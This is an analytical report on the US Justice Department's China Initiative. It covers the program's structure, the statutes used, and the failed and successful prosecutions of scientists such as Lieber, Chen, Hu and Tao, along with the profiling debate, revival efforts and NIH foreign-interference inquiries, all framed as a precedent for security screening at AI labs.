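# The DOJ China Initiative as a Precedent for Security Screening at AI Labs

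## The China Initiative from its launch in 2018 to its end in 2022

From November 2018 to February 2022, the US Justice Department's China Initiative prosecuted economic espionage and related offenses linked to China. It comes up in arguments about AI companies because it is a recent US government search for spies among scientists, many of them born in China, and because most of its best-known cases against university scientists failed. Pressure for a new search is growing. In July 2026, former officials urged the House Intelligence Committee to put more intelligence resources into protecting AI companies from foreign espionage, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026).

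### Launch and structure

Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the program on November 1, 2018, the week before he left office (Lim and Brown, *SinoTech*, 2018). In his speech, *New Initiative to Combat Chinese Economic Espionage* (2018), he argued that Chinese spying was growing fast. Between 2013 and 2016, the Justice Department had charged nobody with spying for China. Since the start of 2017, it had charged three people, and it was prosecuting five more cases of trade-secret theft to benefit the Chinese government. These numbers are small, and they reflect prosecutors' priorities as well as the amount of spying.

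Sessions announced the initiative alongside a large corporate case. A grand jury in San Francisco had indicted the Chinese state-owned company Fujian Jinhua, the Taiwanese company UMC and three individuals over an alleged scheme to steal memory-chip technology from Micron, a manufacturer in Idaho. Sessions put the value of the secrets at up to $8.75 billion. The Commerce Department had already barred Fujian Jinhua from buying American goods, and the Justice Department sued to stop it from exporting products based on the technology. UMC pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in October 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. A federal judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua in 2024.

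The Micron case involved no university scientists, but Sessions also said that Chinese espionage now reached research labs and universities, and he told the new program to work on that too. The Department of Justice (2021) listed ten goals on the program's web page. The first was to identify important trade-secret cases and pursue them to completion. The second was to develop an enforcement strategy for "non-traditional collectors", people who pass technology to a foreign government but are not professional spies. The department gave researchers in labs and universities as examples. The other eight goals ranged from foreign investment reviews and telecom supply chains to unregistered lobbying and bribery by Chinese companies.

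The department's National Security Division ran the program, at first under Assistant Attorney General John Demers. A steering committee included a senior FBI executive, the head of the Criminal Division and the US attorneys (chief federal prosecutors) for the districts of Massachusetts, Northern California, Northern Texas, Eastern New York and Northern Alabama. FBI agents investigated, and US attorneys' offices around the country decided whether to take the evidence to a grand jury and then tried the cases. Another of the ten goals was to give US attorneys intelligence and briefing material for raising awareness in their districts.

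### What prosecutors had to prove

The program created no new crimes. Prosecutors used existing statutes, and five of them matter most for what followed.

| Offense | What prosecutors must prove |
|---|---|
| Economic espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831) | The defendant knowingly stole, copied or received a trade secret, intending or knowing that this would benefit a foreign government or its agent |
| Trade-secret theft (§ 1832) | The defendant knowingly took a trade secret connected to a product or service in commerce, for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, intending or knowing that the owner would be worse off |
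| False statements (§ 1001) | The defendant knowingly and willfully made a false statement in a federal matter, and the falsehood was material, meaning capable of influencing the agency's decision |
| Wire fraud (§ 1343) | The defendant, intending to defraud, used interstate electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money or property through material falsehoods |
| Visa fraud (§ 1546) | The defendant knowingly lied about a material fact in a visa application, or knowingly used a visa obtained by such a lie |

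Economic espionage and trade-secret theft both require a trade secret, which is information that its owner took reasonable steps to protect and that has value because others do not have it. A chip design easily meets this definition, but university research on its way to publication usually does not. Economic espionage also requires a link to a foreign government and carries the heavier penalty, up to 15 years in prison for an individual. Prosecutors can bring both charges, as they did against Xiaorong You, a chemist whom a jury convicted in April 2021.

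Prosecutors can prove false statements, wire fraud or visa fraud without showing that a secret was involved. A professor who leaves a Chinese appointment off a federal grant application can face a false-statement charge for the omission and a wire-fraud charge for the grant money, even if every result of the research is public. Such a disclosure case depends on what the form asked, what the applicant understood it to ask and whether a truthful answer could have changed the agency's decision, so it requires different evidence from a theft case.

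### Talent programs

The accusation against scientists was often that they had hidden their membership in a talent program, a Chinese government scheme that pays researchers abroad to work in or with China. The best known is the Thousand Talents Plan. The Justice Department wrote that these schemes "reward individuals for stealing proprietary information". Investigators had some reason to treat membership as a warning sign, since a scientist with a second, foreign employer has divided obligations, and a contract may promise that employer work an American funder has already paid for.

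Members of China's Thousand Talents Plan committed a crime if they lied about their membership or the income from it to someone legally entitled to the truth, but joining was not itself a crime. Xiao-Jiang Li, a former Emory University professor who belonged to the plan, pleaded guilty to filing a false tax return that omitted his earnings from Chinese universities. James Lewis of West Virginia University, who had signed a Thousand Talents contract in 2017, admitted to defrauding his university. A jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of making false statements about his participation and of tax offenses. None of the three was charged with stealing secrets.

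### The caseload and the drift toward disclosure

In December 2021, Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao published the most detailed independent database of the program's cases in MIT Technology Review. They identified 77 cases with more than 150 defendants. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of all defendants had pleaded guilty or lost at trial by then.

The remaining 75% in the first of those proportions includes cases that were still pending and cases against people who are unlikely to appear in an American court, so it is not a failure rate. For example, a grand jury in Atlanta indicted four members of the Chinese military in February 2020 for hacking the credit agency Equifax. The program's record is quite different for hackers in China, corporate insiders and professors.

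In a letter to congressional appropriators, Chu and Hirono (2025), two Democratic members of Congress, wrote that an increasing number of China Initiative cases concerned false statements and missing disclosures by academics and researchers of Chinese descent, with no allegation of espionage or theft. The Justice Department's own list of examples supports their account. Ten entries dated between March 2020 and May 2021 concern a professor or laboratory researcher charged with false statements, grant or wire fraud, or tax offenses, but not with stealing secrets. Their employers included Harvard, MIT, Ohio State and the Universities of Florida and Arkansas. Theft cases also continued, including one against a couple who sold hospital research on children's diseases to China.

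How far the drift went is hard to measure exactly, because the Justice Department never said what made a case a China Initiative case. Its list of "China-related" examples included a bank-fraud agreement with Huawei's chief financial officer, an advisory opinion on an undersea cable and an operation to delete malicious code from American servers. Chu and Hirono complained that the department neither explained how it applied the label nor published data on the cases. (They also wrote that prosecutors always chose criminal charges over civil penalties, which is not quite right: the list included a civil settlement from 2019.)

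The department's online list of cases also changed over time. In *Watch Out for Unexplained Changes in the DOJ Online Report*, APA Justice, a group that campaigns for Asian American scientists, documented that the department had removed cases ending in dismissal or acquittal without announcing it. These included the case of Anming Hu, a Tennessee engineering professor whom a judge had acquitted, and several visa cases that prosecutors had dropped. A chart by the legal news service Law360 had shown nine acquittals or dismissals among 24 academics and government scientists, and the deletions removed the eight dismissals. Counts taken from the official page after that would have made the program look considerably more successful. Totals therefore differ between sources partly because they used different criteria for including cases and partly because they were compiled on different days.

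### The racial profiling charge

Critics said the program amounted to racial profiling, and they usually pointed out that nearly 90% of defendants were of Chinese heritage. That share is enough to show that the prosecutions fell mainly on this group, and other scientists of Chinese heritage had reason to take notice.

But the figure cannot establish that investigators treated these people differently from others who had done the same things. In a hypothetical case where 100 scientists are hiding ties to China and 90 of them are of Chinese heritage, agents who choose among the 100 without regard to heritage will end up with a list that is about 90% Chinese. If only 50 of the 100 are of Chinese heritage, but agents are nine times as likely to pursue one of them as one of the rest, the list will also be about 90% Chinese. Telling the two situations apart requires a comparison group, either scientists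 of other backgrounds who hid similar ties to China or scientists who hid similar ties to other countries. Nobody outside the department can make that comparison properly without its data on whom it investigated and then left alone.

The department also chose to focus the program on China, and a program that looks only at links to China will mostly find people with those links, however fairly each agent behaves. Whether that focus was justified depends on how much of the threat came from China. On that question, the department relied on two statistics: about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and about 60% of trade-secret cases had "at least some nexus to China".

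Andrew Kim, a lawyer and visiting scholar at the South Texas College of Law Houston, found a lower share than the department did. He examined cases from 1996 to 2020 under the Economic Espionage Act, which covers both the espionage and the theft offense. MIT Technology Review reported that just under half of all defendants in those cases were accused of stealing secrets to benefit China. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Kim counted defendants over 24 years while the department counted cases, and "some nexus" to China is a looser test than an intent to benefit it. By Kim's count, China still accounted for a large part of the caseload, but a good deal less than officials had suggested.

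Kim's more important result is that people of Chinese heritage were more likely than others to be charged under the Act and significantly less likely to be convicted, a comparison the 90% figure lacks. If prosecutors required equally strong evidence against everyone, conviction rates should be roughly equal, so a lower rate for one group suggests that prosecutors charged its members on weaker evidence. This is probably the best statistical support for the accusation of profiling, but it has limits. Defendants who stay in China never stand trial, which would lower the conviction rate for reasons unrelated to bias. Most of the years Kim studied came before the Initiative, and the Act does not cover disclosure cases, which drew the loudest complaints. The Committee of 100, an association of prominent Chinese Americans with a stake in the question, published the study.

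Defenders of the program reply first that the threat was real, and they are right about that. In November 2021 a jury convicted Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of attempting economic espionage and trade-secret theft. Xu was the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States for trial. A judge had convicted Hao Zhang of economic espionage the year before. None of the strongest examples is a disclosure case, so they support prosecuting theft better than they support the program's turn toward disclosure cases in 2020.

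Their second reply is that China recruits through people with ties to it. In a June 2026 hearing transcript published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), a speaker listed talent recruitment, blackmail, and repression of the Chinese diaspora among the Chinese Communist Party's methods. If Beijing looks for helpers mainly among people with family or professional connections to China, even fair enforcement would produce a lopsided list of defendants. This is a good answer to the 90% figure taken alone, but it does much less to explain Kim's gap in convictions, because recruitment patterns affect where agents should look, not how much evidence a prosecutor needs before charging someone.

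### Olsen's review and the end of the program

Matthew Olsen took over the National Security Division in November 2021 and soon began a review. On February 23, 2022, in a speech at George Mason University titled *Countering Nation-State Threats*, Olsen (2022) said that the China Initiative "is not the right approach". The public radio station WFDD (2022) reported that evening that the department was scrapping the program. The department did drop the name and the framework, but what happened to the underlying work is more complicated.

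Olsen conceded that by grouping cases under one label, the department had "helped give rise to a harmful perception" that it applied a lower standard to conduct related to China, or that it viewed people with ties to China differently. He said scientists had told him that the grant-fraud prosecutions could create a chilling atmosphere for research. He also treated the loss of trust as a security problem, because it alienated communities that the Chinese government targets.

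Olsen did not concede that the perception was true, and said he believed that "genuine national security concerns" had driven the department's actions. He described the review as forward-looking, and in the speech he neither withdrew any pending case nor apologized for a failed one. Critics and defenders were both left without a finding on whether there had been bias, and defenders could cite only Olsen's stated belief.

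Prosecutions of Chinese espionage, hacking and export violations continued under a new Strategy for Countering Nation-State Threats, which also covered Russia, Iran and North Korea. The main change was that Olsen's division would now actively supervise research cases. It would weigh the evidence of intent and materiality, and the connection to national or economic security, before deciding whether a case warranted criminal charges or only a civil or administrative remedy. Scientists would get credit for voluntarily correcting earlier omissions and settling the matter with their funding agency. These tests closely match the weak points of disclosure cases, so Olsen probably thought some earlier charges should have met a higher bar, although he did not say so.

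### Civil cases, revival bills and "China Initiative 2.0"

The government was already using a civil remedy, the False Claims Act, which lets it recover up to three times its losses, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard of the truth as well as deliberate lying, and the government only has to show that its claims are more likely true than not. The defendant is usually the institution that applied for the grant. The Van Andel Research Institute in Michigan paid $5.5 million in December 2019 to settle allegations that it had failed to disclose Chinese grants received by two of its researchers. After the China Initiative ended, Stanford University paid $1.9 million in 2023 and the Cleveland Clinic paid $7.6 million in 2024 over undisclosed foreign support. These cases carry no prison sentences, but having to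 pay gives a university a strong reason to watch its faculty more closely.

Members of Congress, mostly Republicans, have tried several times to revive the program. Asia Times quoted Senator Rick Scott as saying that President Biden had "recklessly ended" it while China committed at least 60 known cases of espionage. That number is weaker evidence than it sounds, since cases often become known because investigators have caught someone. In September 2024 the House voted 209 to 206 for a rule to debate a revival bill, according to House Rules Committee Democrats' *H.R. 1398* (2024). The House then passed the bill, but it died in the Senate.

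The next attempt to revive the program was through the budget. The House Appropriations Committee called ending the program "deeply irresponsible," and in September 2025 it voted 34 to 28 for a spending package whose accompanying report included instructions for the Justice Department to restore it. Samson (2026) reported in *House drops effort to revive China Initiative* that lawmakers withdrew the language after civil rights groups objected. The Asian American Scholar Forum's *Community Victory* (2026) credited the withdrawal to a campaign by more than 1,000 professors, researchers and advocates.

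A separate bill, H.R. 1468, has advanced further in the current Congress. The House Judiciary Committee approved it by 14 votes to 9 in March 2026, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts*, and sent it to the full House on June 15. It will lapse if it does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Protect America's Innovation and Economic Security from CCP Act* (2026) would set up a "CCP Initiative" in the National Security Division for six years, with its own resources. The bill repeats the China Initiative's goal about non-traditional collectors in nearly the same words. It would require an annual report on ten subjects, including China's use of AI for espionage, but it does not specifically require the number of people charged, convicted or cleared, so outsiders could again have to count the cases themselves.

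The new program might not change much in practice. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 1468, Protect America's Innovation and Economic Security from CCP Act* (2026) estimated its cost at less than $500,000 over about five years, mainly for writing the reports, because the Justice Department is already working on these threats. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that closing the China Initiative left the country undefended. It also means that the dispute is largely over the label, which Olsen thought had done the damage.

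Some defense lawyers think the China Initiative has in effect resumed without the name. "I think now we are clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0," Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who defended the MIT professor Gang Chen, told an online panel in June 2026. Fisher described a "large uptick" in federal and state investigations of researchers with links to China, with clients searched at home or stopped at the border (Seth, 2026, *‘China Initiative 2.0’*). Clay Zhu, a California attorney on the same panel, said the authorities had moved from criminal prosecution toward civil enforcement, which is less visible and in Zhu's view more effective.

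Fisher and Zhu are well placed to notice a change early, but they see only the people who hire lawyers like them, and there is no public count to check their accounts against. Fisher acknowledged that most of the investigations had not led to charges. The cases that have become public are also somewhat different. *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say* (Samson, 2026) describes the case of Youhuang Xiang, an Indiana University researcher. Federal authorities arrested him in November 2025 and accused him of smuggling E. coli samples and concealing Communist Party membership. The government deported him after he spent four months in detention and pleaded guilty in April 2026.

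## How the cases against scientists were built and why most failed

Two of the best-known cases against professors, those of Anming Hu in Tennessee and Franklin Tao in Kansas, began as searches for spies. FBI agents found no espionage in either case, but they learned that each professor had not reported ties to a Chinese university, and prosecutors charged both men over the omissions. A professor with grants fills in many forms, so omissions were easy to find. Convictions were harder to get because prosecutors had to show that the omission was a knowing lie and material to an agency's decision. For wire fraud, they also had to show that the scientist meant to cheat someone out of money or property.

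### Charles Lieber at Harvard

Prosecutors proved their case against Charles Lieber, the chair of Harvard's chemistry department, who was not of Chinese descent. His research group had received more than $15 million from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Defense Department. In 2012 he signed a three-year Thousand Talents contract with Wuhan University of Technology. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Harvard University Professor and Two Chinese Nationals Charged*, the contract provided $50,000 a month ("up to" that amount in later releases), about $158,000 in living expenses and more than $1.5 million for a laboratory in Wuhan. In return, Lieber was to work for the university at least nine months a year, which included applying for patents and publishing articles in its name.

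Signing the contract was legal, but prosecutors charged Lieber with making false statements about it. In April 2018 he told Defense Department investigators that nobody had ever asked him to join the Thousand Talents Plan. That November NIH asked Harvard about his ties to Wuhan, and in January 2019 Harvard, relying on Lieber, replied that he "is not and has never been a participant". He had also left his Wuhan income off two tax returns and failed to report a Chinese bank account that, by his own estimate, held about $200,000. In December 2021 a jury took less than three hours to convict him on two counts each of making false statements, filing false tax returns and failing to report the account.

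The Lieber case avoided the problems that made most of the others fail. The signed contract and the payments showed that Lieber's answers were false and that he knew it. NIH was funding Lieber when it asked Harvard about him, so it was hard to argue that the answer did not matter. The tax and bank charges did not depend on grant rules. Even so, prosecutors did not accuse Lieber of spying. Thomas, a historian at the American Institute of Physics, wrote in *US Research Security Campaign Under Strain as Cases Falter* (2022) that Lieber came across at trial as careless about his work in China and in his dealings with investigators, not as someone who had set out to exploit American institutions.

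Lieber received a light sentence. According to the IRS's *Former Harvard University professor sentenced for lying* (2023), the judge gave him the two days he had already spent in jail, two years of supervised release with six months of home confinement, a $50,000 fine and $33,600 in restitution. Prosecutors had asked for 90 days in prison and a $150,000 fine. His lawyers had told the court that he had an incurable lymphoma, then in remission.

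Lieber has since rebuilt his laboratory in China. Reuters (2026) reported that he is the founding director of i-BRAIN, a state-funded institute in Shenzhen that works on connecting electronics to the human brain. The institute has its own chip-printing machine, which probably cost about $2 million, and access to a facility with 2,000 primate cages. The technology could restore movement to paralyzed patients. According to the US Defense Department, Chinese military scientists have also studied it as a way to make soldiers more alert.

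Lieber arrived in Shenzhen on April 28, 2025, two years and two days after his sentencing, when his supervised release had just ended. He had already obtained court permission for at least three trips to China in 2024, including one for "employment networking". Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, told Reuters that Lieber was "Exhibit A" for the weakness of American legal tools because he had gone to China the minute his house arrest ended. Gerstell exaggerated the speed of the move, but he is right that the prosecution did not keep Lieber's expertise in the United States. No disclosure case could have done so, because it punishes a lie about foreign work and leaves the person free to do similar work openly once the sentence ends.

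### Gang Chen at MIT

Federal agents arrested Gang Chen, an MIT mechanical engineer and naturalized US citizen, on January 14, 2021. The U.S. Department of Justice's *MIT Professor Indicted on Charges Relating to Grant Fraud* listed two counts of wire fraud, one of failing to report a Chinese bank account and one of making a false statement on a tax return. The fraud charges concerned an Energy Department grant Chen applied for in 2017. Prosecutors alleged that he had failed to disclose several roles tied to China, including advising its government as an "overseas expert" and belonging to at least two talent programs.

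The Justice Department also alleged that Chen had received about $29 million in foreign funding since 2013, including $19 million from the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. MIT's *Letter to the community re. SUSTECH Relationship and Professor Chen* explained that the Shenzhen university had agreed to pay MIT $25 million over five years, with $19 million of it for joint research and teaching. Chen was the first MIT faculty director of that collaboration, but the agreement was with his department. A reader of the allegation could easily have taken the money for personal income, like the salary Lieber received from Wuhan.

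The case against Chen failed because of what the grant form required him to disclose. In January 2022, prosecutors interviewed a senior Energy Department official who was an authority on the disclosure requirements. The Washington Post's *Federal prosecutors seek dismissal of grant fraud charges against MIT professor* (Nakashima, 2022) cites a person familiar with the interview as saying the official confirmed that the 2017 form had not required Chen to list the Chinese ties in question. Thomas reported that the department also said the information would not have changed its funding decision. Prosecutors therefore had neither a clear falsehood nor a material one. Rollins (2022) said in *Statement from U.S. Attorney Rachael S. Rollins on the Dismissal* that new information about materiality had left prosecutors unable to meet their burden of proof.

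That interview took place a year after the arrest and covered what a government form required, which prosecutors could have established before charging anyone. An official from the Energy Department's inspector general's office had even helped announce the charges. Rollins did not explain why her office also dropped the tax and bank-account counts, which were unrelated to the grant. Prosecutors may have seen little point in a trial over an unreported account alone.

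Before the dismissal, prosecutors offered Chen a deal without a guilty plea. He refused because he thought it would not clear his name and might require him to give prosecutors information they would use against others. If he had accepted, the public might never have learned what the form required.

### Anming Hu at the University of Tennessee

The FBI began investigating Hu, an engineering professor in Knoxville, after receiving information that he belonged to the Thousand Talents Plan. Hu denied it in April 2018. At trial the lead agent, Kujtim Sadiku, testified that he had believed the denial but kept investigating. Sadiku learned about Hu's NASA grants from Hu and then had to read up on how such grants worked. He also admitted that he had not reviewed all of Hu's annual reports to the university on his activities. Axios' *DOJ drops cases against 5 Chinese researchers* (2021) called his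 testimony an admission that he had targeted Hu baselessly. Judge Thomas Varlan was more restrained and wrote that the suspicions of espionage had proved unfounded.

Hu did have a second job, under a contract with Beijing University of Technology that paid about $4,700 a month, depending on how long he worked there, and required at least two months a year. He repeatedly answered "no" on his own university's annual forms when asked about outside employment. But he was not very secretive about the connection. His annual reports listed a visiting student from the Beijing university and papers that gave both affiliations.

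In February 2020 a grand jury indicted Hu on three counts of wire fraud and three of causing false statements, over two NASA-funded projects worth $110,000 in total. The charges rested on a rule from Congress that bars NASA from funding bilateral collaboration with "China or any Chinese-owned company". Prosecutors argued that Hu had hidden his Beijing job so that the university would wrongly certify that it was following the rule. The jury deadlocked in June 2021, and Judge Varlan declared a mistrial. The government wanted to try Hu again, but in September Varlan acquitted him on every count. To do so, he had to conclude that no rational jury could convict, even with the evidence viewed in the light most favorable to the government.

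In *United States of America v. Anming Hu* (2021), decided in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee, Varlan first explained why the alleged deception was not fraud, using an example from an earlier appeals ruling. A man who wants change for a dollar gets his neighbor to hurry over by falsely telling her that his child is ill. She gives him four quarters, and he gives her a real dollar. He has not defrauded her, because she got what she bargained for, but he would have if the dollar had been counterfeit. Similarly, NASA had paid for research, and one of its investigators testified that it had received the research and was satisfied with it.

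Prosecutors replied that NASA had bargained for research by someone whose work it could legally fund. This is a serious argument, since several officials testified that they would have stopped to seek advice if they had known about the Beijing job. Varlan rejected it because Hu's affiliation did not affect the work's price or quality, and because the appeals court above him had already overturned fraud convictions over a concealed conflict of interest in a NASA contract.

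Varlan also found too little evidence that Hu knew he was breaking the rule. NASA had issued guidance in 2015 that extended the restriction to Chinese universities, but prosecutors could not show that Hu had seen it, and his contracts did not mention universities. In its standard letter to NASA, the University of Tennessee said that the restriction did not apply to faculty doing basic research, and a university employee had told Hu much the same by email.

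The best evidence against Hu was emails from a scientist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, who told him to leave Chinese institutions out of a proposal because NASA did not allow such collaboration. Varlan accepted that a jury could infer from these emails that Hu knew he could not do the NASA work jointly with a Chinese university. But nobody had evidence that he had done so. Prosecutors instead had to show that Hu knew a professorship in Beijing disqualified him altogether, which is a much less obvious reading of the rule.

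One of the fraud counts was especially weak. Before signing the second NASA agreement in 2018, the university's research administrator had heard there might be a problem with Hu and had asked the university's lawyers to check with federal agents. She was told to go ahead. Prosecutors later charged Hu with wire fraud over the email that sent this agreement to NASA.

### Franklin Tao at the University of Kansas

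Tao's case began with a visiting scholar who was angry about an authorship dispute. She demanded $300,000 from him and threatened to report him to the FBI as a "tech spy". When he ignored her, she sent the FBI an anonymous tip and later impersonated other people to make more accusations.

The evidence that Tao had hidden something was stronger than the evidence against Hu. In 2018 he was negotiating a full-time post at Fuzhou University while working full-time at the University of Kansas. He asked a colleague about splitting his time but said the other university was in Germany. That September he left the disclosure section of Kansas's annual conflict-of-interest form blank, and from December until his arrest in August 2019 he spent most of his time in China. But prosecutors had no direct evidence that he and Fuzhou ever finalized a contract.

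Tao faced seven counts of wire fraud and three of making false statements. Prosecutors dropped two counts before his trial began in March 2022, soon after Olsen announced the end of the China Initiative. The jury acquitted Tao on four counts and convicted him on three of wire fraud and one of making a false statement. Judge Julie Robinson overturned the wire-fraud convictions later that year because the government had not proved a scheme to take anyone's money or property, much the same problem as in Hu's case. She let the false-statement conviction stand and sentenced Tao to time served.

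China Initiative juries convicted both Lieber and Tao, although none of Tao's convictions survived. Some press accounts describe Lieber as the only professor whom a China Initiative jury convicted, which was true only until the verdict against Tao in April 2022. Thomas had written that January that Lieber's was the only trial conviction of an academic "so far".

A federal appeals court overturned Tao's last remaining conviction in July 2024, ruling 2 to 1 that what he left off the form was not material. In *United States of America v. Feng Tao*, Moritz (2024) found that the form could not have influenced any funding decision. The university had sent its last proposals for Tao's work to the National Science Foundation and the Energy Department in late 2017, and both agencies had approved them before he filled in the form in September 2018.

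As a fallback, the government argued that Tao had prevented the university from managing a conflict of interest on the Science Foundation's behalf. But the foundation's policy covered only certain financial interests above $10,000, and prosecutors had not shown that Tao had one. The trial evidence did not show that the Energy Department had any such policy. Prosecutors also pointed out that the agencies had suspended Tao's grants when the matter came to light. Moritz answered that the suspensions came shortly after the indictment, and that the government "may not manufacture materiality by charging someone with a federal crime".

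Judge Mary Briscoe dissented. She noted that under the court's own precedent a false statement can be material even if the official has already reached a conclusion, and that both agencies were still paying for Tao's research when he made the statement. Her point has some force, since an agency would presumably want to know that a scientist it is funding may be taking a second full-time job. The majority replied that there must still be an actual decision for the statement to affect. The ruling does not fully exonerate Tao, because the judges assumed that the form was false and might have ruled differently if a grant application had been pending in September 2018.

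### The 2020 visa cases

In the summer of 2020, prosecutors charged a group of visiting Chinese researchers with hiding ties to China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), on their visa applications. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Researchers Charged with Visa Fraud After Lying About Their Work* named four of them, who were at UC San Francisco, UC Davis, Stanford and Indiana University. A fifth researcher in the group worked at UCLA.

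Some of these allegations were more serious than anything in the professors' cases. Xin Wang, the San Francisco researcher, reportedly told border officers that his supervisor at a Chinese military university had instructed him to study the American lab's layout so they could copy it. Agents said they had recovered a deleted letter in which Chen Song, at Stanford, described the hospital named on her visa application as a false front. Other allegations rested mainly on ties to military universities and photographs of the researchers in uniform. Juan Tang, a cancer researcher at Davis, had answered "no" to the question "Have you ever served in the military?" Her lawyers said she had been a civilian employee of a military medical university and had told Davis about it.

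FBI analysts shared some of the doubts. In a report that Tang's lawyers obtained, two analysts wrote that the visa question "potentially lacks clarity", because some doctors and nurses in the PLA's civilian staff wear uniforms but don't think of themselves as soldiers. They also believed that the PLA was almost certainly using some deliberate concealment. But they found that only two of the six people targeted by the visa effort had connections to technology transfer, Inside Higher Ed reported. The judge in Tang's case had meanwhile thrown out her statements to the FBI, and a charge based on them, because agents had not told her she could refuse to answer.

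Prosecutors dropped all five cases in July 2021, days before Tang's trial. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. prosecutors move to drop cases against Chinese researchers* (2021) reported that prosecutors did not think they could resolve questions about the FBI documents in time. A senior official gave The Wall Street Journal another reason: the usual sentence was a few months, and the defendants had already spent about a year in detention or under other restrictions. This reasoning treats pretrial detention as punishment for people whom no court had convicted, though dropping the cases may well have been a sensible use of prosecutors' time. The dismissals also meant that nobody tested the evidence against Wang and Song at trial.

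The government claimed that more than 1,000 researchers with Chinese military ties left the country soon after the arrests. If so, the charges had a large effect without any convictions, but the figure does not show how many of them posed a risk.

### Common faults

| Defendant | Main charges | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles Lieber | False statements, tax and bank-account offenses | Jury convicted on all six counts (2021) | Lied about a signed contract; hid income |
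| Gang Chen | Wire fraud, tax and bank-account offenses | Prosecutors dropped all charges (2022) | Grant form did not require the disclosures |
| Anming Hu | Wire fraud, false statements | Hung jury, then acquittal by the judge (2021) | No intent to cheat NASA; unclear rule |
| Franklin Tao | Wire fraud, false statements | Jury convicted on four counts; judges reversed all four (2022 and 2024) | No scheme to take money; omission not material |
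| Five visiting researchers | Visa fraud | Prosecutors dropped all charges (2021) | Ambiguous question, disputed FBI documents, short likely sentences |

Unclear disclosure rules weakened every failed case to some degree. University forms, agency policies and visa questions covered different things, and investigators tended to assume that anything missing from one was a lie to the government. The White House did not give agencies guidelines for making their disclosure rules consistent until January 2022, the month the Chen case ended.

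Prosecutors also treated omissions as evidence of a plan against a federal agency, even though there were other explanations. A professor might hide a second job from a dean to protect a salary or a bid for tenure. That could justify firing the professor, but it proves little about intent toward NASA or the Energy Department. Hu first answered "no" to the question about outside employment in November 2013, more than two years before he first applied for NASA money, so he can hardly have done it to get a NASA grant.

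Prosecutors also had no stolen secret to show a jury, and in the Hu and Tao cases they could not prove a financial loss. A direct lie to investigators was easier to prove. The day after the Chen dismissal, the government agreed to drop 58 of 59 counts against Simon Ang, an engineering professor at the University of Arkansas, according to Arnold & Porter's *Uncertain Future for China Initiative After It Closes Two Cases* (2022). Ang pleaded guilty to the remaining count, lying to the FBI about Chinese patents that named him as an inventor.

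The undisclosed work could still be harmful, but the government had ways to deal with it other than criminal charges. David Laufman, who once led the Justice Department's counterintelligence section, told Nakashima that administrative penalties may suit some of these cases better than prosecution. John Demers, who had run the China Initiative, suggested immunity from prosecution for academics who voluntarily disclosed their Chinese government ties, because he thought the government would learn more about the talent programs that way.

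## What the investigations did to scientists and their research

Most scientists suspected of hiding ties to China were never prosecuted. NIH, the main federal funder of medical research, ran its own inquiries alongside the China Initiative, and many more people lost their jobs because of these inquiries than because of the criminal cases. The investigations also frightened researchers who were not under suspicion, and several teams have tried to measure how much work and how many people American science lost.

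### The NIH inquiries

NIH used to encourage work with China. In 2010 it set up a formal partnership with the National Natural Science Foundation of China, according to ProPublica's *The Trump Administration Drove Him Back to China*. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) dates the change to August 20, 2018, when NIH's director, Francis Collins, wrote to universities calling for investigations into foreign influence and undisclosed foreign funding. The China Initiative began ten weeks later.

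About half of the cases began when NIH staff noticed a mismatch between a scientist's grant documents and published work, such as a Chinese grant credited in a paper but missing from the NIH forms. Most of the rest began with a self-disclosure, and about a fifth came from the FBI. NIH then contacted the university, which is the legal recipient of a grant, and the university investigated and decided what to do about its employee. NIH could not fire anyone, but a university with hundreds of NIH grants had a strong reason to satisfy the agency. Hou reports in *More Scientists Dismissed for Undisclosed Foreign Ties, Says NIH* that in the early phase NIH sent about 180 letters to more than 60 institutions, and that some of them let researchers go quietly and refunded grant money.

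NIH published its own tally in *Brief Summary of NIH Foreign Interference Cases* (Valdez, Runko and colleagues, 2026). Between 2017 and June 12, 2026, the agency received allegations about 721 scientists. It raised 273 of these cases with the scientists' institutions, more than half of them in 2018 and 2019. Of these 273 scientists, 122 resigned or lost their jobs. Another 57 stayed, but their institutions excluded them from NIH grants. China was the country of concern in 89% of the cases, and 74% of the scientists identified themselves as Asian.

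NIH found at least one violation it considered serious in 236 cases and no violation in ten. The most common serious violation was undisclosed grant support, and 140 scientists had an undisclosed talent-program award. These findings make it unlikely that NIH was mostly pursuing trivial paperwork errors. But NIH was judging compliance with its own rules, in cases it had picked from a much larger pool, and the counts do not separate deliberate concealment from honest mistakes.

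Courts tested very few of these findings. Valdez and colleagues list three criminal convictions: Charles Lieber, Xiao-Jiang Li and Song-Guo Zheng, a former Ohio State professor. Only Lieber went to trial. There were also three civil settlements, all with institutions. NIH could act without proving that a scientist had knowingly lied, which prosecutors had failed to prove in several of the criminal cases. When a professor resigned, there was usually no decision to appeal. The government recovered or reached agreement on $39.6 million in 55 cases, 49 of them without any action by the Justice Department.

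An outside arbitrator reviewed one of these cases and sided with the scientist. In March 2019 the University of Connecticut suspended Li Wang from research for three years for leaving Chinese connections off NIH applications. She resigned that September, a day before the university was due to fire her. In November 2021 the arbitrator ruled that the university "did not have just cause" for either the suspension or the termination, according to documents collected by APA Justice. NIH still supported the university's handling of the case after the ruling. Wang won a $1.4 million settlement, Inside Higher Ed reported. NIH's backing therefore did not guarantee that a university had treated someone fairly, though one arbitration cannot show how many of the other 121 departures a similar review would have upheld.

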